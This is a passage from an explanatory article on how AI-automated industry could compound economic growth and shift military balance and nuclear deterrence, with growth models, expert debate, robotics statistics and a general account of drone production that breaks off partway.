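# Military and strategic implications of advanced AI that automates industrial production

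## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, compounding growth in physical production. It would begin once machines could build and run the machines that make more machines. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn attention to the idea because AI might supply workers, which no factory can make today. Several researchers argue that the first country to automate its industry could outproduce every rival in weapons, and might even build enough missile defences, sensors and shelters that it no longer had to fear nuclear retaliation. Other researchers doubt that greater production would so easily give a country power over a state with nuclear weapons.

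### The chain of claims

The full argument has seven steps. Most depend on the step before, so a reader can accept the economic claims and still reject the strategic ones.

1. AI becomes able to do the cognitive work that humans do, at a competitive cost.
2. The same AI operates robots, so machines can do physical work too.
3. Machines build more machines, including the robots that staff new factories.
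4. Output compounds, because each addition to the industrial base helps to make the next.
5. A country that begins this growth before its rival has a head start, and turns it into a lead in weapons.
6. The lead in weapons wins conventional wars.
7. The same industrial capacity may also buy an escape from nuclear retaliation, through missile defences, sensor networks that find the rival's nuclear forces, and shelters for the population.

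The AI in the opening claim is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, describes it as AI smart enough to do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. An employer could give it a task and expect competent work, as from a skilled employee. The cost condition matters because an AI that did the work at ten times the wage would change little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a more measurable definition, under which AGI performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

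The term "non-physical" leaves open whether AGI could do factory work. Binder argues that it could, because anyone who can do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, must already be good at spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. An AI with those skills would need only motors and grippers to act on the world. Industrial arms have outdone human arms in precision and force for more than half a century, and technicians have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. But these machines could not see or think, so they needed either motions programmed in advance or a human operator, whom AGI would replace.

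An extra factory is of little use today if nobody is free to work in it. According to Binder, this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Once robots can staff factories, a robot plant could produce the workers for a steelworks, and the steelworks could supply the next robot plant. The country could then put far more of its output back into growth. Binder assumes that the economy grows by making more copies of what it already has, without new inventions. The military argument depends heavily on how short the economy's doubling time is, meaning the time it needs to double its physical output.

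The same industrial base can also make weapons. An automated arms industry would need no human workforce, and Binder expects its owner to need ever fewer soldiers, so a country with a small population could still build a large arsenal. If output doubled every year, a country that began two years before its rival would have four times the production.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, starts its case for the military conclusion from faster invention rather than more factories. Aschenbrenner imagines superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work, providing billions of automated scientists and engineers that fit a century of military invention into less than ten years. In his scenario, robot factories then mass-produce the resulting weapons.

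*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that an AI lead could threaten a rival's nuclear forces before anyone had automated a mine or a steelworks. Much of the price of a missile or a satellite covers design, testing and paperwork, which AI could take over without robots. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Slow progress in robotics would therefore be a serious objection to Binder's argument but a much weaker one to Pimpale's.

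### Nuclear deterrence and the ways around it

A lead in tanks, drones and ships does not settle a contest between nuclear powers. Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by making it expect too much harm or too little chance of success. Among nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. When both sides have that ability, neither can gain by striking first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD). According to Pimpale, MAD has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s.

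A state's capacity for a second strike depends more on how many of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack than on how many it owns. To protect its weapons, the United States spreads them among missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire a nuclear missile and survive by moving and hiding.

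In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and research organisation, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed three ways to take a second strike away from a rival:

- destroy its whole nuclear arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike";
- disable the command and communications networks that would carry the order to retaliate;
- build missile defences so strong that the threat of retaliation is no longer credible.

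A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. The attacker has to find the submarines and mobile launchers, hit each silo almost directly, and do all this before the victim can fire. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, meaning they would retaliate when their sensors detect incoming missiles, without waiting for the first explosion. Pimpale points out that the more retaliating missiles a country can shoot down with missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be.

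Lalwani's list doesn't include shelters, which would reduce the harm a rival's missiles do without affecting the missiles themselves. The threat of a second strike deters because the damage would be unacceptable, so a government that believed its people could survive one might accept a risk that no government accepts now.

Cost has protected the second strike too. Strategists measure this with the cost-exchange ratio: what the defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's spending on weapons. Pimpale gives an example with round figures:

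- One more nuclear missile costs the attacker $1 million.
- The interceptor that stops it costs the defender $10 million.

The ratio is ten to one, so a defender with the same budget as the attacker will lose such a race. The "defender" here is whoever owns the interceptors, which may be the country that started the war and now wants to intercept the retaliation.

AI could help the defender in two ways. The first, which is Pimpale's case, is by making interceptors cheaper. If the price of an interceptor fell to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend ten cents to cancel each dollar the rival spent, and building more interceptors would make sense. The second is through an industrial explosion that enlarges the defender's budget, even if the cost ratio stays the same. If the defender's economy were twenty times the size of the attacker's, it could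 spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spent and still devote only half as large a share of its output to the contest. Aschenbrenner has this sort of abundance in mind when he predicts thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

### Dominance below the nuclear level and strategic monopoly

Writers on AI often describe what is at stake as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines the term as a state's ability to knock out every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

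That is a much higher bar than winning a conventional war, and people who argue about "military dominance" often don't say which of the two they mean. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes these two levels of advantage in discussing what a state could do with an AI-made "superweapon". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the founder of the AI data company Scale AI.

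Hendrycks and colleagues argue that advanced AI could give a state "subnuclear dominance", which would let it project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and the next generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. It might come from technologies that undermine a rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. These include sensors that expose submarines, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, and missile defences that stop the retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to sabotage an AI project that seemed to be heading for such a monopoly.

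Their examples are mostly inventions, but the distinction fits mass production just as well. A country that had gone through an industrial explosion and could win any conventional war would have subnuclear dominance. To reach a strategic monopoly, it would also have to be able to escape retaliation, which is the last claim in the chain. The difference matters a great deal against Russia or China, but hardly at all against a state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

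Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani, explained why. The outcome of a dispute between nuclear states depends less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the greater risk of nuclear war. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces, but it has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russian leaders care about enough, because they can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. Subnuclear dominance would widen the gap in conventional strength, perhaps enormously, but would leave that threat in place.

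### Who made the argument

The economic half of the argument is older than the AI debate. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief began to tabulate what each industry buys from every other. Binder recounts that American military planners later used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. People in online forums linked these economic ideas to AI and nuclear war in 2023, including in an exchange about bunkers for a whole population.

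In June of that year, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, described how AI could speed up AI research in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he warned that a major power left out of the industrial expansion would be "helpless" against one that had gone through it. In 2024, he described in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* how one alliance's small early lead in AI over another could grow into a huge lead in economic and military power.

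Aschenbrenner made nearly the whole argument in one essay in June 2024, from robot factories to the defeat of a nuclear deterrent. Forethought's 2025 paper placed the industrial explosion last, after explosions in AI capability and in technology. In June 2026 Pimpale worked out how cheaper engineering might undo the cost advantage of retaliation, and in August Binder used Leontief's method to ask how fast a fully automated economy could expand.

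In a 2025 commentary for LawAI, Goldstein and Salib wrote that Aschenbrenner could be right about AGI and deterrence, but they were unsure, partly because nuclear weapons are such simple machines that AI might have little to interfere with. The main sceptics are Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who responded to Hendrycks and colleagues in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, reprinted as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). They argue that the winner of an AI race will not be able to impose its will on its main rivals while nuclear deterrents last, and that those deterrents would be hard to remove even for very capable AI.

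## How fast an automated industrial base could grow

### Workers as a manufactured good

As long as factories need people to run them, the size of the workforce limits how much new factories can add to output, and the workforce grows slowly. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman estimated that ordinary human reproduction limits growth to about 4% a year.

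Robots that can staff a factory would turn labour into another kind of equipment. Growth would then depend on how long the whole stock of machines, including the robots and the chips that control them, takes to build a copy of itself. Shulman argues that standard growth models imply very fast expansion in this case. In those models, when labour is roughly fixed, each new machine earns less than the last, until people would rather spend than save. If investors could accumulate labour as well as capital, returns would stay high for far longer, and many people who wouldn't give up consumption for a 2% return would do so for 100%.

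Robot prices give a rough idea of such returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot controlled by capable AI would earn back its price in less than six months. Binder assumes a mass-production price of $30,000 and a human wage of $30 an hour, and gets a payback time of six weeks. An economy can't double that fast, because the factories, electricity and steel that robots need have to double as well.

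### From AI managers to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods, but it has the most explicit estimates of how growth would begin.

At the start, AI would be ahead of robotics, so it would direct human workers. They might wear phones or other sensors, and AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, which they get by multiplying three gains:

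- Better workers: about 2×. In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average.
- Better-run firms: about 3×. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
- More manual workers: about 2×, as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, rounded down to 10. Even 10 looks high, because the gains overlap (a firm is well run partly because it has good workers) and none of them supplies more machines. In Binder's model of the US economy, running every plant every hour of the week only a little more than doubles the maximum growth rate, so existing equipment doesn't seem able to support a tenfold gain.

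Once robots can do all physical work, the useful measure is how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate by two methods that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the first doubling would take about a year.

One way to estimate the growth rate is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital, so factories that made only more factories could double that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

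The other estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that works day and night and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the cost of the factory is spread over many years. If the factory has to pay for itself in one year instead of ten, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold, and building it very quickly adds to the cost. These corrections raise the doubling time to between one and two years, but savings on human designers and managers bring it back to about one year.

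Each adjustment could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious in their appendix than in their headline estimate, concluding that the first doublings would take "a few years". They also note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled in about two years when demand was strong.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to produce, because the same factories could make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data on how fast robot costs fall, so they use data from other industries. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

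How quickly the growth rate rises matters more than the first doubling time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the three after that nine months, so the number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the same increase would take seven years.

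In the final stage, very small machines would build almost anything that physics permits. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the fastest doubling time machines might ever reach is days or weeks. This stage is the most speculative part of their account, and a country could gain a large industrial lead without reaching it.

### The maximum growth rate of a machine economy

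Binder starts from national statistics instead of robot prices. An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. An imaginary economy makes only one product, a machine that can serve as material, tool and worker, and produces $100 billion of it a year.

- Production uses up $40 billion of that output as inputs, so *a*, the share used up, is 0.4.
- It takes $80 billion of equipment to produce $100 billion a year, so *k*, the capital needed per unit of yearly output, is 0.8.
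- Five per cent of the equipment wears out each year, so *d*, the rate of depreciation, is 0.05.

If the owners reinvest everything that remains, the growth rate *g* is:

g = (1 − a)/k − d = 0.6/0.8 − 0.05 = 0.70

After the cost of inputs, $60 billion remains. Of this, $4 billion replaces worn-out equipment and $56 billion adds to a stock of $80 billion, which is growth of 70% a year. At that continuous growth rate, *g*, output doubles in just under a year (0.69 divided by *g*).

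In this example, the growth rate depends on how much people consume, how much equipment production needs, and how soon new equipment enters service. If people consumed $54 billion of the $60 billion, growth would fall to 2.5% a year, similar to a rich country's growth today, and a doubling would take 28 years. If production needed twice as much equipment, the doubling time would rise to 2.1 years. If new equipment took six months to enter service, the doubling time would be about 16 months, because the smaller economy of six months earlier would have made each delivery.

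The full calculation has the same form, with large tables in place of *a*, *k* and *d*. US government statisticians publish how much each industry buys from every other, and Binder uses the tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, works with the 398 sectors that fit into a square table. Each sector's output has to cover the inputs that other sectors use up, replacements for worn-out capital, and new capital. Binder sets consumption and foreign trade to zero and looks for the mix of industries in which everything grows at the same rate:

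g B v = (I − A − D) v

Here *v* lists the size of each industry, *A* holds the inputs each industry uses per dollar of output, *B* the capital it needs, *D* the yearly replacement of that capital, and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. With a single industry, the equation reduces to the formula above. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest *g* that such an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it.

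Binder then adds the machines that would replace people. A $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time manual workers, because it works around the clock. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires a share of a data centre, where $425,000 of equipment replaces about 130 people. The computing figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's processing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

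The table below gives the doubling times, in years, that follow from the growth rates in the series. Each row adds another cost to those included in the rows above it.

| Included in the estimate | Machines run as much as now | Round-the-clock running, with normal downtime | Every machine runs every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
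| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Household consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

This is the basis for Binder's claim that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The last row uses a textbook rule for how much people would choose to consume. Binder's essay gives a simpler case, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

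The result is fairly robust, though less so than Binder suggests in the essay. Binder writes there that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but in the series the same rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years when machines run as much as they do now.

The model has 398 sectors, but the government reports capital for only about 70 broad groups, so an industry with unusually expensive equipment gets the average figure for its group. The model also leaves out foreign trade, which means assuming that Americans could make what they now import with the methods of their existing industries.

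Estimated doubling times are similar in other rich countries. Binder repeated the US calculation with less detailed data for 18 rich countries and found an average of 1.3 years, with Germany slowest at 1.8. He found no reliable data for China, but guessed in reply to a reader that it would grow somewhat faster because its production relies more on labour and less on machinery.

In an automated economy, labour is cheap and machinery limits growth. American methods of 1947 would support faster growth than those of 2017, since a steel mill in 1947 employed more people and used less equipment per ton. In the third part of the series, Binder combines such older methods with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and removes offices and other things only human workers need. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. He calls this part a grab bag of effects, each with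 its own uncertainties.

### The slow first years

Those doubling times apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and no existing economy does. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output but would make up 17% of that mix. Construction would have to rise from 4.7% to nearly 20%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change year by year across 71 sectors, with consumption at or above today's level. In the model, output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months because the country now makes so little of them relative to what rapid growth would require. Electricity grows the slowest of the important sectors because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital.

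If machines run as much as they do now, electricity output takes 4.3 years to double. Running them around the clock cuts this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it to about four years. The next doubling takes roughly two more years. With a lower savings rate of 30% and a one-year delay on all new capital, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

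The model calculates the best possible path, as if a planner with perfect foresight chose every investment. Real investors would make mistakes and might hesitate at the start, as Binder acknowledges. But the economy would probably have already shifted somewhat towards machinery and automation by the time AGI arrived.

The slow start weakens a simple version of the military argument. Binder claims that a two-year head start means four times the production, but this is true only once production is doubling every year, and by his own figures, reaching that rate takes several years.

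### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists doubt that growth would ever reach such rates. The economist Benjamin Jones set out their main objection in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI could bring growth of 30% a year. Jones thought this very unlikely, mainly because of bottlenecks.

When an industry becomes far more productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Activities that improve slowly then come to make up most of it, a pattern economists call the Baumol effect. In Jones's example, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester in 2018, yet agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent.

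In their exchange, Jones and Davidson each worked out what would happen if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive and left the other half unchanged. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. They disagree about how easily people can replace scarce goods with plentiful ones.

In Davidson's formula, output grows by a factor of (1/2)^(1/ρ), where ρ is negative and moves further from zero as substitution gets harder. His value of −1/2 gives a factor of four, and a value of about −1.7 would give Jones's 50% increase. Even a fourfold increase is only two doublings, after which growth would slow until AI learned some of the remaining tasks.

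In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, but human labour improves slowly and holds growth back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes from their work the condition that growth explodes only if automation removes every "weak link" in production, and proposes that the last weak link will be human checking of AI's work. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% would limit how fast the economy could grow.

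Other models allow for explosive growth. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a core of industries automates early while most of the economy still relies on people. Growth still explodes, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because data improve the tasks machines already do, help automate new ones and never wear out. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another 2026 model in which bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion as long as automation spreads fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows the opposite case for AI research. When the share of work that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks take up a growing share of the cost and eventually limit progress. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether growth would explode, because the answer depends on how quickly the last human tasks disappear, which nobody has measured.

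Binder's main reply to these economists is that GDP is the wrong measure, because it depends on prices that an industrial explosion would radically change. He forecasts physical output instead. The economist Phil Trammell makes a related point in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, noting that real GDP "is not a quantity". Jones's corn example supports Binder's argument. The corn harvest grew enormously while its share of GDP collapsed, and the size of the harvest is what matters for military purposes. A machine economy also doesn't need babysitters or singers to build more steelworks.

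This answers the objection about services, but not the one about tasks inside the industrial supply chain. If every chip factory needed a machine that only people could maintain, physical output would stall too. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines this case. Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills which come easily to people, such as handling objects, can be hard for machines. If computing power is limited, some essential physical tasks may stay too expensive to automate. If computing power grows without limit, human labour remains essential only if at least one of those tasks is impossible to automate at any price. The paper assumes that such bottleneck tasks exist but doesn't identify them.

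Binder's rougher estimate for tasks of this sort is that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short again. This assumes that a former accountant could learn to repair chip-making equipment, perhaps with AI giving instructions. If retraining went badly and a country reached only a quarter of that output, it would still produce five times as much as before.

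Shulman looked for physical steps that extra labour couldn't speed up, such as a crystal that takes a fixed number of days to grow. He found no good candidate that would stop fast growth, and invited others to suggest some. The most common suggestion is chip factories. Shulman replied that chipmakers expand slowly today because they fear that demand will disappear and because skilled staff are scarce, and that AGI would ease both problems. One of Binder's readers argued that chips might well become the bottleneck after a few doublings. Binder answered that chips need only a small share of total capital, but admitted that he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that grouping industries into broad sectors might hide such a bottleneck.

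### Building times, permits and politics

Jones raised another difficulty, which applies even if machines can do everything. At 30% growth a year, an economy would double about every two and a half years, and it would have to keep replacing its equipment and infrastructure with something better. Owners of the old equipment, and workers whose skills had lost their value, would try to stop this. Governments already struggle to manage such conflicts at ordinary growth rates. New technology also needs experiments, and Jones wrote that an AI whose theories called for a bigger particle collider would still have to wait for somebody to build one.

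Binder avoids part of this objection because he assumes no new inventions, only more of the same factories. His economy still has to build them quickly. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took 168 days, which shows that fast construction is possible, but most factories take one to two years.

Even with a two-year wait for every structure, the economy in Binder's results doubles in about 17 months if it runs around the clock. This helps explain why Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, a 2026 interview with Binder, describes roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. The faster estimates of four to eight months are less robust, because a delay slows growth more when the economy would otherwise have doubled in the meantime. They also assume AGI removes all the time firms now spend on permits and paperwork.

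A government could also forbid the factories altogether, but Shulman argues that some other government would allow them. He gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which has tried to diversify its economy beyond oil by offering businesses a favourable environment. He expects that seeing such a country grow rich from automation would encourage stricter countries to relax their rules. Nuclear power is the obvious counterexample, since regulation made it uncompetitive in most countries. Shulman thinks the comparison fails because the gains from nuclear power were modest and a few permissive countries could not supply the rest of the world. Countries also did not risk becoming militarily helpless by building too few reactors.

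This reply is persuasive that the growth would happen somewhere, but less so about when. A small haven would start with little industry and would have to import machine tools and chips from countries that might refuse to sell them. Starting small also delays growth. In Binder's simplest model, total output doubles in about five years if an economy puts 13% of its output into an automated sector, but takes about twelve years if it puts in 0.1%.

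Sustained growth of 30% a year seemed extreme to Jones, but a limited period of it, perhaps a decade, seemed more plausible. This matters for the military argument because ten years of such growth would make an economy almost fourteen times as large.

### Energy, minerals and waste heat

Energy is the tightest physical limit in Binder's figures. An economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil while building its capital stock. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. Switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth, because both need more capital than fossil fuels. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that solar power equipment takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, far longer than any other sector takes. If the economy ran entirely on solar power, it would double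 in about 17 months instead of seven.

Storage could make this worse. Binder's earlier solar estimate included only four hours of battery storage. When a reader objected that this was too little to keep the power on, he agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

Better technology could greatly loosen this limit. Today's solar panels are built to last for decades, and most of their mass is there to help them withstand the weather. Binder sketches a system designed to last one year, with thin panels made from materials that industry doesn't yet produce at scale. He estimates that energy supply would then allow the economy to double every 9 to 23 days, although the need for chips, robots and other complex machinery might well make growth slower.

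Minerals matter less, because mining accounts for only about 1% of US output, so even large increases in its costs would do little to slow overall growth. Iron and aluminium are abundant. Copper is the most worrying of the bulk metals, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use and doubling the capital stock would require about as much again. Miners would have to dig poorer ore, and in an economy ten times the present size, each ton of copper would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment as now. This estimate probably doesn't hold for even larger economies, because below a certain grade the copper is locked inside ordinary rock and takes vastly more energy to extract. Manufacturers could switch from copper to aluminium for most electrical uses.

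Waste heat sets the final limit on industrial growth on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and enough of it would warm the planet directly. Shulman compares human energy use, roughly 10^13 watts, with the 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. If industry could safely use 5% of that sunlight, it could grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings. One country could therefore outgrow another long before heat ended an industrial explosion.

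### When growth might start

These calculations start from the day machines can do all industrial work, so none of them gives a calendar date. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

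Forecasts from late 2026 cover much of that range. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median date of 2040, with about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. This is still much earlier than he expected in 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel they thought AGI was about three decades away.

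Forecasts of growth differ just as widely. Economists on the podcast *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics* were astonished by a model whose default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, researchers discussed growth of 10% a year and joked that economists would call them insane. At 10%, an economy takes more than seven years to double.

The short forecasts mostly concern cognitive work, and factories would probably be automated later. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical tasks to take longer to automate because data about them are expensive to gather and robots take years to build in large numbers, while a company can copy a trained AI millions of times at once. If AI could do all industrial work by 2028 and the build-out began immediately, Binder's figure of four years would put the first doubling of electricity in about 2032. Erdil's median date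 would put it in about 2044.

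## Weapons production and military supply today

In late 2026, machines are still some way from doing all industrial work. AI systems do much of the cognitive work at the leading AI companies, but the robots that might work in a steelworks or missile plant are slow and few, and they need people to keep them running. Arms factories are short of more than workers, so AI's effect on weapons production depends on which shortages it could relieve.

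### Industrial robots

Most industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, lift or assemble at a fixed spot. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, counts them every year. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025. That brought the number in operation to 5 million, 9% more than a year earlier.

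| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States, and more than the rest of the world combined. Worldwide growth of 9% a year means doubling about every eight years, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doubling after full automation to take about one year. The IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, a third more than in 2025. Robot makers evidently aren't planning for an industrial explosion this decade, though they would have little reason to until a robot could do a new job without weeks of programming.

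### Humanoid robots

Robot arms work best when engineers design the whole production line around them. Most car factory halls were designed for people. *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz on humanoids in car factories, says that rebuilding such a hall often costs more than the robots do. A humanoid could in principle take over a person's job without a rebuild. The fast growth estimates assume robots of roughly this kind.

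Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids there are. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two:

- about 19,100 worldwide, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, whose figures appear in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026);
- over 22,000 worldwide, from Counterpoint Research (2026);
- nearly 25,000 worldwide, from the market researcher IDC, as reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026);
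- over 40,000 from China alone, from a Chinese industry group.

Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, notes that the Chinese group didn't disclose how it counted shipments. Company filings are more reliable. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Many of the best-selling models are small. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts worldwide sales of humanoids taller than 140 cm at about 7,000 in 2025, and adds that most humanoids do specialised work and often need a remote human operator.

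The same firms disagree about how the robots are used. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70% of shipments as industrial and commercial, while Counterpoint Research assigns over 60% to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. They may differ partly because "commercial" could include entertainment, such as a dancing robot rented by a shopping centre. On Counterpoint's figures, factories received about 2,900 humanoids in six months, roughly one for every hundred industrial robots they installed.

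A trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, best shows how a humanoid performs at work. Over eleven months, a Figure 02 robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about one every 50 seconds. It did only this task, in an area BMW had prepared for it. Centrum.cz reports that humanoids slow down or stop when a part changes or lies in an unexpected position. BMW's logistics chief told the *New York Times*, as quoted in AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*, that humanoids are "still slower than humans".

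Humanoid systems are also expensive, at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns each (roughly $100,000 to $230,000), several times the $30,000 that Binder assumes for mass production.

Robots are getting better at working in unfamiliar places. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a September test in which Figure's robots tidied rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never seen. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model that Figure had trained without its data on human behaviour. This large gain came from data alone and suggests that the often-quoted finding that robots fail nine out of ten everyday tasks is out of date, though a 44% failure rate would still be too high for a factory.

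### Factories with few people

Some factories already run with almost no workers on site. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* reports that by 2003 the Japanese company Fanuc had a plant near Mount Fuji where robots built about 50 other robots a day, unsupervised for up to a month. Xiaomi's "dark factory" in China makes 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. According to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, machines do 81% of the work on the line, while people supervise and maintain them.

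Robots were assembling robots at the Fanuc plant more than twenty years ago, but explosive growth in production did not follow. An assembly line makes one product from identical parts, and it still needs motors, bearings and chips from other factories.

### Building a cheap attack drone

The small attack drones that Ukraine uses by the million are similar to hobby quadcopters and are produced in four steps. They have no rocket motor, and they use a camera with a radio link instead of a seeker, the device that guides a missile to its target.

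1. Parts. Machines cut or mould the frame in minutes, and most of the electronics come from the consumer market. Materials set the pace, above all the permanent magnets in the motors.
2. Explosives. Chemical plants make the charge, and safety rules limit where they can stand and how quickly they can expand.
3. Assembly. Workers solder and screw the parts together. Labour sets the pace here, but the work is easy to teach and a small workshop can do it.
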